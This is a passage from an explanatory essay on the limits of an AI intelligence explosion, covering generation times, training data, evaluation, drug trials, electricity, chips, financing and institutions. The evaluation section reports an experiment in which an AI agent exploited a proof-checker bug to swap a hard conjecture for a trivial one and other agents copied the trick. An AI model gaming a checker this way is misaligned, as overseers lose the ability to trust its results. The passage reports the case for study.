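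Nobody expects the time between AI generations to reach zero in practice. According to Chan and colleagues, the main training run for a frontier model can take three months or more. In their tenfold scenario, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month run, each model would need to be about 100 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace.

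Companies can avoid some of the waiting by continuing to improve an existing model with further training or better tools, or by making training more efficient. But a company that makes training ten times as efficient has to choose between finishing the next run much sooner and using the same three months to train a much better model. Competition might push it towards either. Ord notes that some loops are already very short, since an AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but expects each of these loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

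Ord's result still allows very fast growth. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the generation time falls from a year to a month and then stays there. Capability would go from doubling every year to growing about 4,000-fold a year. Growth like this never reaches infinity, but it would easily count as an intelligence explosion in the usual loose sense. Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up while the generation time falls, continuing at a fast but steady rate once it stops falling, and finally levelling off.

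Ord also shows why early measurements can't settle how the process will end. Capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue that pattern forever without becoming infinite, though many people would conclude from those three months that it was heading for infinity. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR tests, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked originality. Ord suggests that companies should have to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

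### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth. These views are compatible, since someone can think an explosion unlikely and still rank it among the worst dangers.

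Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected that coming up with ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had watched sceptical predictions fail. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so they may have held that view before working there.

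Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic has since reported, so some of the doubts may be out of date.

More recent forecasts point to earlier dates. In a METR survey from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the typical skilled forecaster 8 percent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a better than 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous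 view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. This forecast and Clark's are about when machines will be able to do the work, and even if both are right, progress could still slow down afterwards if *r* turned out to be below 1.

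## Whether data and experiments limit what intelligence can discover

An AI able to replace the best AI researchers would still need something to learn from, and it might run out of text. Once it was better than any human expert, people might be unable to tell whether its answers were right. And some facts come only from experiments that take months or years, however intelligent the experimenter is. AI companies have found good ways around the shortage of text, at least in some subjects. They have made less progress on judging superhuman answers, and they can do very little to speed up experiments that depend on processes such as cell division.

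### The shortage of text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Models have grown faster than the supply of new text. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write extra examples, but they may have little to teach a system that already outperforms them.

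One way to get more training data is to use text that other models have written, but doing this carelessly makes models worse. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that performance levels off and can decline when models train repeatedly on their own output. Errors build up from one copy to the next, and copying adds no information unless a check rejects some of the output.

In mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by running the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. The improved model tries harder problems, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training,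 which often use artificial tasks of this kind, have begun to need as much computing power as text prediction, or more.

The method fails if the model never succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, a hundred attempts have about an 87 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution for it to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly produce none.

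It also fails if the checker makes too many mistakes, and this gets worse as problems get harder. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer but also passes 1 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 2 percent of the time, about a third of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right 0.1 percent of the time, about 91 percent are wrong, and the model mostly learns to make mistakes that the checker misses.

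Companies have other sources of data, such as simulations and conversations with users. People also learn from far less text than models do, so there may be much more efficient ways to learn. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage will probably slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for subjects with quick and reliable checks, which include much of AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive in biology.

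### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the difficulty of measuring general intelligence beyond human level quickly enough to guide training. Developers often compare a model's answers with those of experts, but this doesn't work when no expert knows the answer or when checking one answer would take an expert a year.

Tests can be unreliable even when experts know the answers. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-graded six widely used physics tests. Of the 250 answers marked wrong that they examined, only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. Leading models had scored as low as 30 percent, but scores rose to as high as 94 percent after the researchers fixed the faulty questions.

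So the models were much better at physics than their scores suggested. Training a model on those answer keys would have taught it to give wrong answers. The physicists could find the faults because they could work out the right answers themselves, but they couldn't check a system this way if its physics was far beyond theirs.

A capable AI may also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. AI systems might therefore help police each other, provided they have somewhere to report cheating and don't collude.

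Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to build tests that keep up with AI as it improves. AI could write the tests, for example with one system setting problems for another to solve. Or developers could judge systems by open-ended results such as scientific progress, although these arrive slowly and are a noisy measure of ability. Testing is easier in subjects where checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took a supercomputer.

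### Discoveries that people can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of such a subject, and two results from 2026 show how far AI can get there. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The technology site The Decoder reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

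In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true" can all hold at once. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations to try. Faster methods than trying them all existed, but the hypothesis held that each added variable would multiply the time needed by even the best method by at least some fixed factor greater than one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a method that beats this limit, with no human input. OpenAI published its own refutation with a computer-checked proof.

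Neither answer was in any training text, so models can discover things their authors didn't know. It is harder to say how original the discoveries are. Zhang (2026), in *Can AI achieve "Einstein-style" scientific breakthroughs?*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the Erdős result a real conceptual advance. He thinks so because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, but he notes that it was combining ideas from the existing literature.

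In both cases, people had also posed the problem precisely decades or years earlier. The pattern is similar in theoretical physics. In a February research roundup, Anthropic (2026) discussed a paper in which physicists chose the problem and a model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. The roundup left open how far this would extend to less orderly problems.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's experience fits this, since the models that finish week-long programming tasks couldn't design a useful evaluation. The historian Benjamin Breen found something similar when he used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on old manuscripts and ciphers. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*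 (2026), he writes that models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the documents are online and someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

Breen also expects historians working with these models to make many advances, which he says was not true a year earlier. So AI is improving at open-ended work too. Part of the gap may be due to measurement, because there is no score for how good an interpretation of the French Revolution is. But developers can directly improve a model's proofs by training it on checked attempts, and they have no equally direct way to improve its interpretations, so there is good reason to think much of the gap is real.

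### The abstraction barrier

Open-ended work includes choosing a problem and inventing the concepts needed to state it. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts. People formed ideas such as force by observing and acting on the world, whereas a language model learns them from what people have already written. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier".

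Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it is limited to what people knew before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

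They are probably right, but no human could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries and many experiments to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did, and whether thousands of copies could keep taking steps. Genewein and colleagues accept that groups of AIs might become superintelligent even if the barrier held back each individual AI.

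Tom Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. He distinguishes it from deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many examples.

He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion one of its basic assumptions, that an object's inertia and weight are proportional. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A machine looking for better predictions would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory, and adding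 a planet would have been simpler than curving space.

Zahavy does think a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also have caught the mistake that made Einstein and Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which could have saved about two of the eight years between Einstein's first idea and the finished theory. Zahavy even thinks AI could have spotted the conflict between Newton's physics and electromagnetic theory that prompted Einstein's work. He claims that models can't do the remaining step, choosing new assumptions, but he bases this on one historical case, not on experiments.

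### Models that stop in the past

In February 2026, DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He would count success as AGI. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes also testing whether AI can rediscover other scientific breakthroughs.

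A system that passed would refute the abstraction barrier, at least in that case. Failure would be less informative, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed. A system could therefore fail and still easily meet DeepMind's median-human standard for AGI.

Several people have tried smaller versions. Zhang describes a model called Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. Hla showed it evidence that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the language of old physics books without understanding it.

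According to its published description, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was also trained with reinforcement learning on contradictions of this kind. Even its good answers are therefore hard to interpret, because someone who knew what was eventually discovered had picked out the observations that mattered, and noticing them is a large part of the discovery.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. *Introducing talkie* presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that this model can still name the US president of 1936, and Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Later knowledge can get in because some documents have the wrong date and because libraries add modern notes and stamps when they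 scan old ones.

Luo and colleagues removed as much of this as they could from a collection of texts from 1700 to 1913, which left 54 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, almost 300 times as many. The 1913 model got 27.9 percent right on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Unfamiliar modern wording may partly explain the low score. Even so, a model this weak was unlikely to discover general relativity, so we can infer little from the failures so far about what a much stronger model could do.

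The same problem affects *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which trained a tiny model on Earth-centred astronomy. The model sometimes produced phrases about a moving Earth but never reasoned coherently towards the idea.

An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues is more informative because data was plentiful. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, then checked whether it had learned the law of gravity. They found a different incorrect law for each system. This supports Zahavy's worry that a model can make good predictions without finding the principle behind them. But the model was specialised for orbits, so the result doesn't settle whether a leading general-purpose model, which can write equations and test them, would fail in the same way.

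Researchers can also test current models on findings published after the models' training data ends, which avoids the need for old texts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this for materials science and gene regulation. It argues that a model's capacity for discovery depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data, a number that researchers had earlier linked to models making things up. If that is right, a model that proposes more discoveries will probably also propose more falsehoods, and someone will have to check which proposals are true.

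### Drugs and the pace of biology

In many sciences, checking an answer takes a physical experiment, which, as Kelly argued, can't be sped up by intelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can simulate a whole organism accurately for long. Researchers can verify whether a drug works, but this may take ten years.

AI has shortened the early steps of drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the drug rentosertib. The company chose a molecule for further development about 18 months after starting the project. It says it chose 22 such molecules between 2021 and 2024, taking an average of 13 months each, compared with two and a half to four years for conventional projects.

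The next steps were much slower. Insilico began testing rentosertib in healthy people by early 2022, and Nature Medicine published the first results from patients in June 2025. In the trial, which had 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. These results are encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug works. Larger trials for this disease usually follow patients for about a year.

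BIO, an American trade group, calculated in 2021 that successful drugs take about 10.5 years on average from their first human trial to approval, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. If the work before human trials takes another five years, and AI cut that to one, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 11.5, or by about a quarter.

Biology accounts for only part of the remaining time. Each patient in the rentosertib trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted more than a year, partly because doctors had to find suitable patients. AI might make that search considerably faster, but testing for side effects over one year would still take a year.

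### Getting more from fewer experiments

People who expect rapid progress, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, reply that science would need far fewer slow experiments if researchers chose them better. Drug development has plenty of room for better choices. By BIO's figures, companies start human trials of about 13 drugs for each one that wins approval, and only 29 percent succeed in phase II, which usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug helps patients. If better hypotheses doubled that rate, companies would need to start trials of only about six drugs for each approval, though no single trial would be faster.

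The evidence for this is mixed. In 2024 a team led by Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs discovered with AI had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. But only four of the ten tested in phase II had succeeded, which is roughly normal. AI seems to have helped companies design better molecules without yet helping them choose the right biological targets. Ten drugs is a very small sample, however, and companies discovered all of them with much weaker AI than they have now.

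Prediction can also replace some experiments. Kohli (2026), a DeepMind researcher, cites AlphaFold and GNoME, a system that predicts stable materials. The best evidence is AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, each of which could take months or years to work out in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over 50 years, and few other fields have such a collection. When DeepMind announced 380,000 promising materials from GNoME in 2023, experimenters had independently made only 736 of them.

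A deeper limit on simulation is what the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls "computational irreducibility". Even someone who knows a system's rules may have no shortcut for working out what it will do. An ASI that knew all the chemistry of a liver cell might have to simulate the cell moment by moment, and a detailed enough simulation could run more slowly than the cell. An approximation would often be good enough, but somebody would have to check it against real cells first.

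Robotic laboratories could run many experiments at once, which helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each lasting six months, and each result determines which of ten possible experiments comes next. The project would take five years. The laboratory could save time by running every possible follow-up in advance, but doing the first three steps at once would take 111 experiments, and doing all ten would take more than a billion.

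If AI could narrow the ten possible follow-ups to two each time, the laboratory could run all ten rounds at once with 1,023 experiments and finish in six months. Better hypotheses and parallel laboratories would therefore save much more time together than separately. Zhang reports that research teams have begun to explore systems in which AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out, but it is too early to know how often AI can narrow the choices this much. Even if it can, the project can't finish sooner than its slowest experiment, and researchers would still need ten years to show that a vaccine protects people for ten years.

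## Whether energy, chips and money run short

Automated laboratories, and the AI researchers that would direct them, need a great deal of computing power, which requires chips, electricity and money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, assuming that all three continue to be available.

### If spending stops growing

The tenfold figure combines yearly gains from hardware (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and algorithms (3-fold). If spending stayed at its current level, the other two would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year. The table also includes cases in which algorithms improve more slowly or not at all.

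| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 3 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 1,800-fold | 4.6 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 1.5-fold a year | 2.25-fold | 58-fold | 8.5 |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold | 17 |

Even a 1,800-fold increase would let a company that can run 1,000 AI researchers today run 1.8 million equally able ones in five years, or fewer if it wanted better researchers that needed bigger models.

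The 4.5-fold rate is probably too low at first, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to the chips they already have. If spending had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, the stock of computing power would grow about 2.1-fold in the first year, and its growth would then slow towards 1.5-fold a year. Later, 4.5-fold may be too high. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If chip sales stopped growing, manufacturers might not pay for that research.

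### Whether better algorithms need bigger computers

The largest factor, algorithms, may also depend on spending. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that even an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore be one invention becoming more valuable as companies trained bigger models.

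A similar improvement came in 2022, when researchers found that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this saved little computing power in small training runs but made the larger runs of 2023 about 3.7 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubled 11.7 times between 2012 and 2023, and that these two improvements account for more than 10 of the doublings. Everything else they included made training only about 2.6 times as efficient.

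The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. If the 63 percent gain reflects training runs that grow about fourfold a year, the same relationship implies a gain of only about 15 percent a year for runs that grow 1.5-fold.

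Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study as finding progress of 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and 1.5-fold in small ones, which is where the table's slower rate comes from. Slower growth in computing power could also make new algorithms harder to find, because an idea that works very well in a huge model may show little benefit in a small test.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers newer models and finds faster progress, about sixfold a year. But its main method assumes that an algorithm helps equally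 at every scale, so it can't settle the question.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite, that AI's progress on long tasks is proportional to the growth of computing power. If computing power grew at half its former rate, the length of task AI can complete would double about every 262 days instead of METR's 131. If computing power stopped growing, task length would stop growing too. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers could turn to algorithms suited to a fixed supply of chips. Algorithmic progress would probably continue if spending stopped growing, but at well below threefold a year.

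### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expects this to reach about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 3 percent of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) cites a slightly higher IEA forecast from November, of roughly 1,000.

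The world as a whole can generate this much electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. That two-year increase is more than four times what data centres would add in five years.

Delivering the electricity to a particular site is harder. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. Better equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. The problem is especially serious in the United States, where data centres will account for about half of the growth in electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity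 demand to surge through 2030, report finds*. Local opposition adds to the delays, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Some developers are avoiding the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. To do this reliably, they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are in short supply. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Only about a fifth of these projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily quicker.

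The IEA also expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If computing per unit of electricity grew 1.5-fold a year, as computing per dollar does, total AI computing power would grow about 23-fold over those five years. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI, it would grow almost 400-fold. Growth in computing power will therefore slow sharply unless chips' energy efficiency improves much faster than this or the IEA's projection is far too low.

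### Chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The IEA expects the shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Extra processors wouldn't help much, because large models already spend a lot of time moving data between memory and processors, and between chips.

For the AI industry as a whole, memory is probably the first limit. A developer without a grid connection can build somewhere else or generate its own power from gas, but nobody can make a leading AI chip without memory, and three companies produce nearly all of the kind needed. For many individual projects in the United States, the first limit is getting a grid connection. Electricity could become the main limit more widely once memory makers have expanded production.

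China has the opposite problem. It has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

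The gap in total production is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power will shrink from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's.

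Chinese developers can partly get around this by buying foreign chips. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, the Council estimates, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. But the software is evidently good enough for some purposes. TechNode reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models.

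### Who is paying

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, 1.8 times the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. That growth is already well below the 2.5-fold growth in the effective-compute estimate, although AI spending may be growing faster than total capital spending.

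Spending couldn't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much longer anyway. At that rate, these four companies' spending would rise from $740 billion to about $29 trillion in 2030, close to today's American GDP. Even at 1.8-fold a year, it would reach nearly $8 trillion, or about a quarter of today's GDP. Spending will therefore have to grow more slowly before 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow very quickly.

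These four companies and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The commitments cover data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means that they spend more cash, including capital spending, than their businesses bring in.

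Companies have to cover the shortfall with savings, borrowing or money from new investors. In late November, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Those features could make trouble in one place spread more easily. In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company failed, the chipmaker would lose both its investment and a customer.

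### How AI could pay for its own growth

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, simulates how this spending could eventually pay for itself. In the model, increases in effective compute let AI do more of the economy's work, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The model also includes constraints that slow this cycle, such as limited energy and the extra cost of expanding production quickly. Users can also make the simulated investors uncertain about how much work a given amount of computing power will automate.

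Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres and earns $130 billion from them after running costs. It can then build 30 percent more next time. That is growth of 30 percent a year if the earnings arrive within a year, but less than 7 percent a year if they take four years. To grow 2.5-fold a year without outside money, the company would have to turn every $100 billion into $250 billion within a year.

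AI companies' sales have grown quickly, but investors still pay for much of the expansion. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By the end of November its annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months, according to Fortune.

The loop could break because businesses are slow to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. A gain of that size across the American economy would be worth about $440 billion a year, less than the four companies' capital spending in 2026.

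It could also break because AI companies collect too little of the value they create. If competition keeps prices low, most of the benefit goes to customers and can't be used to repay bondholders. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them.

Lenders could lose patience as well. *GATE* assumes a single planner who invests for the good of the whole population and can wait for the returns. A real company has to pay interest every year, and might go bankrupt before a worthwhile investment pays off. Waiting is especially expensive with chips, because they become outdated within a few years. Many of the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid before the crash of 2000 were still useful a decade later, but today's AI chips probably won't be useful for that long.

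### How quickly AI and robots could build more

AI can already ease some of these shortages without building anything. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that improved the circuits of production chips, and the IEA says AI can help operators get more out of existing power lines. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

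Adding physical capacity takes much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. Two nuclear reactors in Georgia took about ten years to build. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting approval before main construction could start. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it put the computers in an existing factory building.

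Robots could work day and night, but they would speed up only part of expanding chip production. Suppose a chip plant takes four years to build, two for construction and two for installing and adjusting the machines. If robots made construction four times as fast, the plant would still take two and a half years. Each chip then spends about three months passing through the plant, and construction robots would not shorten that.

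If robots, chip plants and power stations could together build a complete copy of themselves every two and a half years, their capacity would double in that time, whereas the world's AI computing power has recently been doubling about every seven months. To match that pace, robot builders would have to become very fast or build several copies at once. Computing power could grow so quickly partly because companies were drawing on existing factories, workers and electricity. Robot builders would matter most after companies had used up the spare capacity in the rest of the economy.

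### Which limits could stop superintelligence

Electricity is unlikely to stop ASI permanently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so half a million brains would use about 10 megawatts, 1% of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. Computers may never be as efficient as brains, but brains show that a great deal of intelligence is physically possible with very little energy. More construction can solve grid queues and the memory shortage, so they are likely to delay ASI by years rather than permanently.

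A loss of funding could cause a longer delay. If investors withdrew, AI companies might cut their spending instead of holding it steady, and effective compute would grow more slowly than in the table's 4.5-fold case. Progress could still resume once chips became cheap enough and algorithms efficient enough to attract investors again.

Progress toward ASI would stop permanently only if several things failed together. Suppose ASI needs a million times today's effective compute. If only hardware improved, getting there would take about 34 years, and chips might reach their physical limits before then. If algorithms had also stopped improving and nobody could afford enough chips to make up the difference, ASI would be out of reach by present methods. Reaching it would then require a different way of building AI, which researchers could look for even while computing power stood still.

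## Whether institutions slow the use of advanced AI

A company with enough chips, electricity and money can run a lot of AI, but other people decide what happens to the AI's output. Regulators have to approve a new drug before doctors can prescribe it, and an employer may have to reorganise a department before new software saves any time. Steps like these can delay the effects of an invention by years even when nobody wants to ban it.

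### The view that people and organisations set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they accept that it may transform society, but they expect this to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, developing products, people deciding to use them, and whole industries adapting, which is slower. Narayanan gives an example in slides with the same title. Language models made AI code editors possible, and some people now use those editors to make simple apps. The last stage would be extreme personalisation of software.

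Each stage has its own speed limit. The essay *Lab vs. Life* points out that AlphaZero needed three hours of training to surpass every human at chess, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have taken 20 years. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but Waymo had to test its cars carefully on real roads at each step. Good results in development can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-software company Epic that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms.

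Their main historical example is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI, except in fields such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. That exception may now cover more fields, since an AI has found the core of a major result in computer science without human input.

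In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think it hasn't done so yet. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, but also people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Sceptics often say that AI won't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but think the next step is to ask how to make them faster. On this view, the pace of change depends partly on whether people reform institutions.

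### From discovery to everyday use

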